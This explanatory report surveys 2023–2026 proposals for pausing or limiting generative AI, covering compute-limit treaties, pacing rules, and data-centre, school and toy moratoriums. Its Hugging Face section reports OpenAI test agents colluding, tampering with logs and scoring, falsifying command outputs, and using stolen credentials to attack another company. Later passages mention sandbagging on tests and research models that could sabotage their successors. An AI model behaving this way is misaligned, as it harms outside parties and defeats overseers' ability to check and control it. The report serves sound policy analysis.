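# How Much AI Society Should Tolerate: The Questions a Moratorium on Generative AI Would Need to Settle

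## What a moratorium is, and who has called for one

A moratorium on generative AI would suspend a named activity, such as training more capable models or selling access to them, until a set date or until a stated condition is met. Generative AI models produce text, images, code or actions in response to instructions. Most of the proposals concern only frontier models, those at or near the highest capability anyone has reached. Campaigners made the first well-known proposal in 2023, and the requests since then have varied. By the autumn of 2026, a US senator had introduced a bill, dozens of civil society groups had asked for a worldwide halt, and the heads of the leading AI companies had said publicly that the technology was moving too fast.

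### Training, deployment and the words for stopping them

Developers train a generative model by running huge collections of text, images or code through a very large network of adjustable numbers, which a computer changes little by little until the network predicts the material well. For the most advanced models, this takes thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Further training on graded examples teaches the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Deployment means putting the trained model to use. It often begins inside the company, where staff use the model to write code or run experiments before any outsider has seen it. Release comes later, when the company sells access through an app or publishes the model for anyone to download.

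A government or a company can step in at any of these points. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) describes three cases from the summer of 2026. US officials made OpenAI delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went out of service for several weeks under export controls. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted a research prototype that it had used internally and never meant to release. None of these was a halt to training, which was the goal of the first well-known call for a moratorium.

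*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a moratorium in the ordinary sense of a temporary suspension, or pause. It asked for at least six months without training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The letter expressly did not ask for a pause on AI development in general, and its proposal would not have affected people's use of existing chatbots.

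A ban has no planned end. In *Pause AI Development NOW*, Bernie Sanders (2026), the independent senator from Vermont, asked for both an immediate pause in advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Pacing slows the growth of models' capabilities without stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls for pacing but rejects a full pause, writing that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. Sanders also wants AI to slow down, but his plan would stop the training runs that Amodei's would allow to continue.

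### The calls of 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on extreme risks from technology, dated its letter 22 March 2023, about a week after GPT-4 came out. The institute called for the pause to be public and verifiable, to include every key developer, and for governments to impose it if the companies did not agree quickly. AI laboratories and independent experts would use the six months to write shared safety rules for advanced AI, which outside auditors would oversee. Fortune (2023) pointed out that the letter included no method for verifying that training had stopped.

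More than 31,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause. No leading company paused, and no government intervened. Amodei still thinks a pause at that time made little sense, because nobody could say what to do with the extra months. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so safety researchers had little such behaviour to study. This argument is about timing, so someone who favours a pause now could accept it.

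The Future of Life Institute's next major call, the Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025, set no time limit. The one-sentence statement asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it will be safe and strong public support for it. Its signatories disagree about what to call this. One of them, writing in Asia Times, described a global ban and contrasted it with the temporary pause of 2023. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. The prohibition counts as a moratorium because it has conditions for lifting it, but it could last forever if nobody meets them.

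The statement drew a wider range of signatories than the 2023 letter, including Nobel laureates, evangelical leaders, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry, and more than 134,000 people have now signed it. It did not lead to a prohibition. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter reported that the policy analyst Dean Ball and others objected that the text gave no details of how to carry out a moratorium, which they said would be hard. The writer Scott Alexander and others replied that a statement of consensus gives people a reason to work out the details. Less than a year later, and after a break-in, Ball, who was by then at OpenAI, signed a letter asking for some of that work to begin.

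### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results. Most of the later calls for a slowdown mention the incident. The main independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff members and one from the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

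In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a scrap of data that proves the break-in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw did not let anyone in. Agents stuck on these tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and noticed traces of other agents at work in a shared store of software packages. On the evening of 8 July, one of them turned the store into a message board. Roughly 1,200 agents used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

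*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents worked out within four hours how ExploitGym generates its flags. That would probably have been enough to pass. But the agents had read the paper describing the test and expected the automatic scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained the wrong way. They spent days working together to fool this check, although as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built one. They tried to swap the target programs for weaker ones, alter their own logs and tamper with the scoring. Some deliberately ended their runs to collect information for the others, risking failure on their own task.

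The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this on 11 July. One agent had found login credentials and designed a malicious dataset upload that made Hugging Face's server return unrelated files. About 700 agents joined in. METR found that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, whereas early press reports said they were stealing the answers to the test. The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Nolan reports that Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion without help, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

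The agents did try to hide evidence, as Sanders and others have said. METR found falsified command outputs, all of them small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, and that they had the scorer in mind. What the investigators could establish was limited because OpenAI set the scope, which left out the quality of its safeguards and a later compromise of its own systems, and because they had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable.

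Most of the activity came from an unreleased internal model, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released, accounted for roughly 5%. This may be the most useful fact for anyone designing a moratorium, because a moratorium on public release alone would still have allowed the test.

### The calls of 2026

On 28 July, about two weeks after the attack, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It had over 1,200 signatures within a day and 1,386 by September. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and legal means of slowing frontier AI development, in case the world should need them. They did not ask any company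 to slow down in the meantime. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thought this restraint was the letter's great strength, since people who disagree about whether to slow down today can still agree to prepare. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter understated the danger. Soares wrote that if experts disagreed as sharply about the safety of a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, told reporters that he had discussed with the White House the need to slow development, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*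 (2026) reported.

Sanders went further. In August the senator wrote to Altman, Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg asking them to pause, and quoted their own safety pledges (Stanciuc, *Bernie Sanders just told three AI CEOs to stop building*, 2026). The public call for a pause and a ban followed on 3 September and opened with messages from the Hugging Face agents. On 23 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented the bill itself, which Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) describes. It would stop development of the most advanced systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, after which companies would need federal approval before deploying such a system. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Giella's *Bernie Sanders Declares National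 Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* reports that Sanders was still asking the Senate to act after the November elections, and was now calling AI a "national emergency".

Amodei's essay appeared on the weekend of 12 September. Amodei attributed a change of mind about speed to the Hugging Face incident and to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

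Within a day, the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI had agreed that development should slow. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, doubted that much would come of it. Each company fears that rivals will take advantage if it slows down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell that week. The agreement is better evidence of what the executives were willing to say than of what their companies would do.

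Governments took up the subject at the United Nations the following week. Aguirre (2026) reports in *Statement* that 22 countries backed a declaration that AI must stay under human control. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) describes what seems to be the same text as an appeal by 21 countries and the European Commission for mandatory testing and perhaps an international oversight body. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

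The broadest demand came on 29 September, with more than 60 signatories according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The text, in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026), calls for an immediate worldwide halt to the development, deployment and sale of frontier AI, and asks investors to stop funding it. The halt would last until five conditions are met, including independent certification of models and legal liability for executives. Unlike the 2023 letter, this demand would affect ordinary customers, because companies would have to withdraw their best models if they could not sell or deploy them. It is hard to tell how many models would be withdrawn, because the signatories define frontier AI by its potential to cause severe or widespread harm but do not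 say who judges that potential. By early December 2026, no government had imposed such a moratorium.

### What a moratorium has to settle

Anyone who wants to turn one of these calls into a rule has to answer these questions:

- What stops? Training, release, a company's private use of its own models and the building of data centres are all candidates. The September statement asks companies to end deployment but leaves that word out of its demand to governments.
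- How much everyday AI should people put up with in schools, toys, publishing and offices, where the worry is usually something other than catastrophe?
- How large a risk of catastrophe is tolerable, and over what period?
- What would a delay cost, and who would bear the cost?
- What evidence is enough to start a pause? Must its supporters prove danger, or must developers prove safety?
- Who decides: the companies, a national regulator, a legislature, or some international body?
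- How long does the pause last, and what would people have to show before it loosens or ends?

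## What would stop: data centres, training, AI-run research or release

A moratorium could stop companies from building data centres, training stronger models, using AI to do AI research or releasing new products. Inspectors can check some of these activities more easily than others, and the easiest to check are not always the ones that create the danger.

### Building data centres

The only statewide moratorium in force in the United States is on data centres. On 14 July 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed an order that stops the state from issuing certain environmental permits for data centres able to draw 50 megawatts or more. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) explains that the pause lasts until officials finish a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities. Hochul expects the study to take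 about a year, though the order sets no deadline. According to MeriTalk's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, the order does not affect local permits or projects whose applications were already complete, and it exempts sites used mainly for research, education, medicine or manufacturing.

In June, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on state permits for data centres of 20 megawatts or more, a lower limit than in the governor's order (Davis Polk, *New York State enacts data center moratorium*, 2026). The bill had still not reached Governor Hochul's desk on 2 December (Dalban, *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*, 2026). By July, fourteen state legislatures had introduced restrictions (Data Center Watch, *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026), but most restrictions in force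 were local. Maine's lawmakers approved a statewide moratorium and the governor vetoed it.

The federal proposal, announced in March 2026 by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, is much broader. Sanders's office described it in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI". Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres anywhere in the country. It covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale", a term it does not define. It also covers any site above 20 megawatts that has liquid cooling or supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, even if the site has nothing to do with AI.

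The halt would last until Congress passed laws requiring federal approval of AI products before release, sharing the gains from AI with workers, and protecting electricity bills, the environment and local communities. Those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. American companies could not send chips for AI data centres to other countries until those countries had comparable laws. Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in June, and *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, 2026) lists its nine cosponsors. Neither version has become law.

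A ban on building large data centres is easy to check. Inspectors can see building work, cooling equipment and power lines, and the federal bill would let the Energy Department inspect sites and subpoena records. But existing data centres could still train and run models of any strength. A company could also move chips from serving customers to training, build abroad, or spread new capacity over several small sites. The bill would count neighbouring sites under the same owner together, but count sites in different counties separately.

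New York has good reasons to worry about its grid and its water, but a limit on megawatts is not a substitute for a limit on training, because even a small site can do a lot of training. Suppose an H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia, uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling. A site just under 20 megawatts could then run about 14,000 of them. If they worked together efficiently, they would need less than a day to pass the absolute limit on training in the strictest detailed treaty drafted so far.

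### Training above a compute limit

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted that treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want a halt that could last decades, led by the United States and China and enforced worldwide. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

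Anyone could train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without permission. Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over the training code and give inspectors access to the data before starting. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods on an approved list. Training above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Models that existed before the treaty could be trained further with at most 10^23 FLOP. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for uses it judged safe, such as self-driving cars and medicine.

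The upper limit is low on purpose. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Companies could keep running these models and selling access to them, but they could not train another one of the same size.

Scher and colleagues would enforce the limits by controlling the chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to bring every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a declared and monitored site. The threshold is based on how long an undeclared cluster would take to reach each limit. Running at a realistic speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 operations, the lower limit, and two years to perform 10^24, the upper limit.

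At the declared sites, inspectors would use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun some of the work that operators reported. They could also limit the speed of the connections between chips. With 2025 methods, training a model requires chips to exchange far more data than inference (running a trained model) does, so chips joined by slow connections can serve customers but are of little use for training. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch those chips off.

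The most common objection is that violations would go undetected. In 2023, Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* argued that they would be "nearly impossible to detect" without a whistleblower, because data and computing power are easy to get and have many innocent uses. This is less convincing for very large training runs, because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about data centres with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. The objection is therefore stronger for small clusters, which matter more each year as training becomes more efficient.

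### Why the treaty restricts research as well

Brookings also asked whether a moratorium would cover work that makes powerful AI possible with less training. The treaty's most controversial part does cover it, restricting research into better ways of training general-purpose models, training across scattered clusters, and faster chips and ways of making them. An international office would decide which of this research to prohibit and which to allow under monitoring. Scientists could still work on AI for particular purposes, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, provided the work did not advance general abilities.

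Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They support it anyway because models improve through both more computing power and better algorithms, and limiting only one would leave the other unrestricted.

A limit on compute alone would become less effective over time because, by one estimate, the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. A developer could then use 16 chips for about a week to build the equivalent of a model the treaty forbids today, without telling anyone. Regulators could keep lowering the limits, but eventually they would have to inspect home computers. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about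 seven on its own, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

A limit on research alone fails for a simpler reason, because companies could still scale up existing methods. The research group Epoch AI, which the treaty's drafters cite, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five each year.

The logic is sound if both trends continue, but the research rules would be much harder to enforce than the limits on chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at roughly 5,000 people, few enough to follow. But around 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A large secret project would probably attract attention, though the drafters concede that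 three people with an unusual idea and ordinary computers might not.

### Training above a capability threshold

People worry about what AI models can do, and compute is only a stand-in for that. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict them before training a model. A capability threshold, a level of ability at which a restriction begins, therefore works only if someone tests the model during or after training. The treaty they propose would let inspectors ask for copies of the unfinished model during medium-sized training runs and order a pause if they found worrying abilities.

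A threshold has the benefit of leaving harmless models alone, however large. *What's in a Pause?*, a contribution to a 2023 online debate, suggests sorting future models into those that are banned, those that need approval and those that anyone may deploy. Developers could go ahead with a system if they showed it was low-risk, though the post does not say how they would show this.

The measurement is the weak point. An inspector needs access to every internal model and a set of tests that developers have not trained for. A company could make its model underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Even without sandbagging, a result may not hold for long, since the same model can often do more once engineers give it better tools or instructions. A model that fails the test also already exists, so someone has to secure it or delete it.

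### Using AI to do AI research

A model that can do AI research creates a problem for the treaty because it could find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for the missing chips without any forbidden training run. Governments would then have to control inference as well, which takes more intrusive inspection because they would need to know what the model was working on. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Less than a year later, the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* warned that AI might soon automate AI research.

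About a week after that letter, in August 2026, a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project published *How to pace the US frontier*, which sets out four possible rules for this stage. The US government could impose them on American companies without waiting for a treaty. Three would restrict how companies use their chips and models. The fourth would cap each company's estimated risk, for example at 1% a month.

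The first option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those used only inside the company. The government could require companies to use their chips only to serve outside customers and to leave the rest idle. Sales would continue, but frontier training would have to stop. An auditor would need to check only that each chip in use was serving a real customer. The AI Futures Project, which treats this option as a stopgap, points out that companies could stockpile training data before the pause began and that their engineers could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

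The second option sets minimum shares. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A company could get around this by calling ordinary research "safety". The AI Futures Project doubts that a regulator could reliably tell the two apart, so it would require companies to publish the results of everything they did with the safety share, and nearly all the code. A company that used this share to improve its models would then also be helping its competitors.

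Requiring companies to publish their safety experiments may lead them to leave out their best methods, which would make the research less relevant to the models they actually use. For this reason the safety share would start at about 5%, low enough that companies would do little harm even if they misused all of it. The group assumes in its modelling that even with a 25% share, safety work would help capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute.

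There are ways around the customer share too. A company could pay an outside firm to generate training data with its model and then buy the data back, or it could train on its customers' conversations, so companies would have to agree to do neither. The proposal also sets shares as percentages, so the number of chips in each share grows with the company. A 5% share of 100,000 chips is 5,000 chips, and after an expansion to a million it is 50,000. A data-centre moratorium looks more useful alongside this proposal than alone, because it would limit the total number of chips.

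The third option, an alternative to the second, would let companies use a model in their AI research only after a set time, perhaps nine months, had passed since it finished training. They could sell a new model immediately but could not use it to help build the next one until then. The public would therefore have access to each model before it was used for AI research, the reverse of the usual order. It would also take longer before the models doing the research were capable enough to sabotage it or to shape their successors to their own ends.

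Of the three options, stopping AI-run research would slow progress least while models are weak, and more as they do more of the research. People who doubt that AI will speed up AI research have little reason to oppose it, since they would expect it to change very little. But auditors would have to review a model's work and decide whether it counted as AI research. Much of that work is ordinary programming, and a company could describe it as such. The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for safety research and testing, but would drop them if companies abused them.

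All three options depend on auditors with roughly the access that employees have, backed by whistleblowers and heavy penalties.

### Public release, and whether training is the wrong target

Release is the simplest thing to observe, because customers have to be able to find a product to buy it. An inspector would mainly have to watch for companies that put a stronger model behind an old product name or gave selected clients a "test" version that never ended. If only release stopped, training, internal use and research would all continue. Even the voluntary pause that campaigners asked for in 2023 might have had no more effect than this. *What's in a Pause?* raises the worry that companies would carry on as before and "delay releases slightly".

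Some critics think products are nonetheless the right place to intervene. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected to the 2023 letter on the day it appeared. OpenAI was already letting other companies build GPT-4 into their apps and connect ChatGPT to outside services, and the moratorium would have done nothing about that. Narayanan found this omission "just plain puzzling", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Is the letter calling for a pause on AI an impossible ask?*

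Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil, that a pause on new models would fix none of the harms they listed, which came from models already in use. The news site CNET had published 77 financial articles drafted with an automated tool and later found errors in 41 of them. Image generators had used artists' work without paying them, and users had extracted confidential details from nearly every chatbot on the market. Kapoor and Narayanan wanted product safety and consumer protection rules tailored to each application. They also thought it was too late for containment, since a compressed model about as capable as GPT-3 could already run on a laptop.

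They were right about existing products, and supporters of a halt largely accept this. Scher and colleagues say that nobody can stop people from using models that developers have published, and they try only to prevent large modifications. A limit on training would do little for someone concerned mainly about bad medical advice or unpaid artists.

But some dangers arise before there is a product to regulate. The attack on Hugging Face came mostly from an unreleased model. Kapoor and Narayanan had expected new risks to come mainly from connecting models to the outside world. The attack partly supports this view, because the agents did their damage by running commands and using stolen credentials. It also shows that a company can make those connections itself, long before a customer does. Product rules and development rules address different harms, so a government worried about both would need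 both kinds of rules.

### A stronger model that stays inside the company

Suppose a company trains a new model with 10^26 FLOP in a data centre that opened last year. The run takes three months and uses 40% of the company's chips, while the rest keep serving customers. The new model is better than anything on the market, but the company does not sell it. Its engineers use it to write and test code for the next model, and customers keep getting the old one.

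| Rule | Does the company break it? | When could an inspector know? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | No, it has built nothing | Never |
| Compute limit of Scher and colleagues | Yes, by a factor of 100 | Before training starts, if the chips are monitored |
| Capability threshold | Yes, if the model tests above it | During training or after it |
| All compute for customers | Yes | On the first day of training |
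| 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Yes, because only 60% is left for customers | On the first day of training |
| Only models at least nine months old for AI research | Not by training the model, but by using it on the next one | When the engineers start using it |
| Ban on public release | No | Never |

Small changes to the story would alter some of these answers. If the company had fitted the training into 5% of its chips, it would have kept to the minimum shares but waited longer for its model. If it had used the model only to handle its accounts, the nine-month rule would not have applied.

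The release ban could make matters worse, since a company barred from selling its best model would still have a strong incentive to use it internally. The nine-month rule would reverse that incentive, because the company could sell the model at once but would have to wait before using it to build another.

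## How much everyday use is too much: schools, toys, publishing and work

A halt to frontier training would leave today's chatbots in classrooms, toys and offices. Whether these places already have too much AI is a separate question from whether a future model could cause a catastrophe. A parent may want chatbots out of primary schools while thinking talk of extinction is silly, and fearing extinction may not stop a researcher from happily using a chatbot to write emails.

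The University of Ottawa's *The cost of intelligence*, a guide to the harms of generative AI, compares the question with drug safety. Governments withdraw a drug that causes too many bad reactions, even if it helps other patients. Sutcliffe (2023), writing for the Carnegie Council, similarly wanted an immediate recall of chatbots until companies could prove their software was safe. But regulators approve a drug for particular illnesses at particular doses, while the same chatbot can explain a French verb, write a pupil's essay or invent references for a scientific paper. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for a few weeks in 2023, but newer measures are narrower.

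Some rules ban a kind of AI use, no matter how rare it is. Others cap how much people can use AI. Still others keep AI out of a setting, such as a classroom, even for uses that would be fine elsewhere.

### A banned use: fake nude images

Nudification apps turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes. The EU's ban on them began to apply on 2 December 2026, through three provisions in the AI Act's article on prohibited practices (Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*). Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports that EU lawmakers agreed on the ban in May, after global outrage over nudes that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made of people without their consent.

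A ban on specialised apps alone would have missed Grok, which is a general chatbot. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026) explains that companies may not sell an AI system whose purpose is to make nudified images, or one that lacks reasonable safety measures against making them. The ban also applies to those who deploy a system to make them, and it covers child sexual abuse material. Companies can still sell general image generators that have such measures, though much will depend on what regulators accept as reasonable.

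A single one of these images harms the person it shows, so nobody has proposed a tolerable number per month. Michael McNamara, who helped steer the law through the European Parliament, said in its *AI Act* announcement that the apps exist to humiliate and degrade people, overwhelmingly women. The ban is permanent, but the same law gave companies up to 16 more months to meet the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act’s clock* (2026). Lawmakers who agree on banning one clearly harmful use may still want looser rules for AI in general.

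### A cap: two scientific papers a month

Scientists use arXiv, a free online server, to share papers before other scientists have reviewed them. On 1 October 2026, it limited each submitter in every field to two papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explained that the time it took to write a paper used to limit submissions, and volunteer moderators could handle the few people who submitted far more than others. AI tools have removed that limit. Boboris called the cap a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

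| Month | Papers submitted |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026, the last month before the cap | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month under the cap | about 42,000 |

The October figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions had grown by an average of 2.8% a month over the previous two years, and at that rate October would have brought about 41,500. So there is no sign that the cap reduced submissions in its first month.

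One month is too short to judge the cap's effect, but there are reasons to expect a small one. A limit of two doesn't prevent growth that comes from many people submitting one or two papers each. The physics blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so large teams can take turns. The cap may still improve the quality of submissions. 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI that rejected papers count towards the two, which gives authors a reason not to submit weak ones.

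A California law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026 limits how long minors can use chatbots and requires chatbot companies to alert parents if a child seems at risk of self-harm. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law.

### Settings without AI: schools and toys

American cities and states have gone furthest in keeping AI away from children. These are the main measures of 2026:

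| Where | What stops | For how long | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City schools | Pupils' use of generative AI, from preschool to 8th grade | One year | Began with the 2026–27 school year |
| Los Angeles schools | All pupils' use of generative AI on school devices | The 2026–27 school year | In place by September |
| Chicago schools | Generative AI in schools | Three years | A pledge by school board candidates |
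| California | Making and selling chatbot toys for children under 16 | Four years | Signed on 10 September |
| New York State | Making and selling chatbot toys | Five years | Lawmakers have approved it |
| US Congress | Making, importing and selling chatbot toys | No planned end | Introduced in April |

New York City's moratorium affects nearly 600,000 pupils, about two-thirds of those in the city's public schools. NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) sets out all three kinds of limit. Pupils up to 8th grade, when they are about 13, may not use generative AI at school. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade. In high schools, up to 50,000 pupils can try five approved tools under a teacher's supervision, mostly with strict caps, such as 15 minutes a week for a reading tool called Quill and 20 for a maths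 tool called Edia. The policy makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and those on career courses such as computer science. Teachers may still use AI to plan lessons.

The city does not explain why 15 minutes is right and 30 would be too much. The head of Tech:NYC, an industry group, welcomed the policy but wanted high schools to eventually allow more than an hour a week. One state legislator defended the policy by citing METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, which has little relevance to a supervised reading exercise.

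Fortune (2026) reports that in April a coalition of more than 250 doctors, child development experts and advocacy organisations asked for five years without generative AI, from preschool to the end of high school. Two months later, most of the City Council asked for two years. A petition by the campaigner Leonie Haimson, *Please enact a two-year moratorium on the use of generative AI*, would also have stopped new contracts for AI products and paused those that mine pupils' data. The city settled on one year, during which a panel of pupils, parents, teachers and experts will study the effects and publish recommendations.

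In Los Angeles, administrators imposed the moratorium on their own authority, and school board members learned of it at a committee meeting. They did not object to the policy itself, though one was uneasy that the board had never authorised it. The moratorium applies only to the district's devices, and the district has no policy yet for pupils' own phones and laptops (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Even on school devices, a ban is hard to carry out because software companies are building AI into so many ordinary tools (Klein, 2026, *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*).

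Research on AI in education is mixed. Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* (2026) mentions studies in which personalised AI tutors improved learning, and others that linked getting AI help with essays to weaker critical thinking. Some states are instead considering compulsory AI education. FutureEd (2026) lists bills in Alabama and Missouri that would require AI coursework for graduation, and one in Hawaii that would require a six-week course. These bills do not necessarily contradict New York's policy, since a school can teach teenagers how AI works without giving it to seven-year-olds. New York City's high schools will offer two 45-minute lessons on the subject.

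The toy moratoriums are based on more direct evidence of harm. According to *First-In-Nation AI Toy Moratorium Moves to Governor’s Desk*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, researchers found AI toys that discussed sex in detail and told children where to find matches and knives. Padilla's bill passed the California Assembly 74 to 1 and the Senate without opposition (LegiScan's *CA SB867* (2026)). An analysis for an Assembly committee lists paediatricians among the supporters and retailers among the opponents. Padilla wants to use the four-year moratorium to write safety rules for these toys.

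New York's bill, *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires several state agencies to conduct a study and repeals itself automatically. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes’ Moratorium on AI Chatbot Toys Passes State Senate* (2026) announced the bill's passage in the Senate on 2 June, and Pluribus News' *New York passes 5-year ban on AI toys* later reported that lawmakers had approved it. The federal bill described in the Office of Congressman Blake Moore's *Congressman Blake Moore Introduces Bill to Ban Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (2026) would impose a permanent ban.

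Under California's two laws, a ten-year-old will be able to talk to a chatbot on a phone, within a time limit, but no shop may sell the child a teddy bear with the same chatbot inside. This difference makes some sense if young children are more likely to trust a teddy bear, or if parents supervise toys less closely than phones, but it is otherwise hard to justify.

### When harmless uses add up

Some worries about everyday AI do not depend on any particular use being harmful. The argument goes like this:

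1. Each single use of AI does little or no harm.
2. Many such uses together do serious harm.
3. The person who uses AI gets the benefit, while other people bear most of the cost.
4. So nobody has much reason to stop, and one person who did would barely change the total.
5. Bringing the total down therefore takes a limit that applies to everyone.

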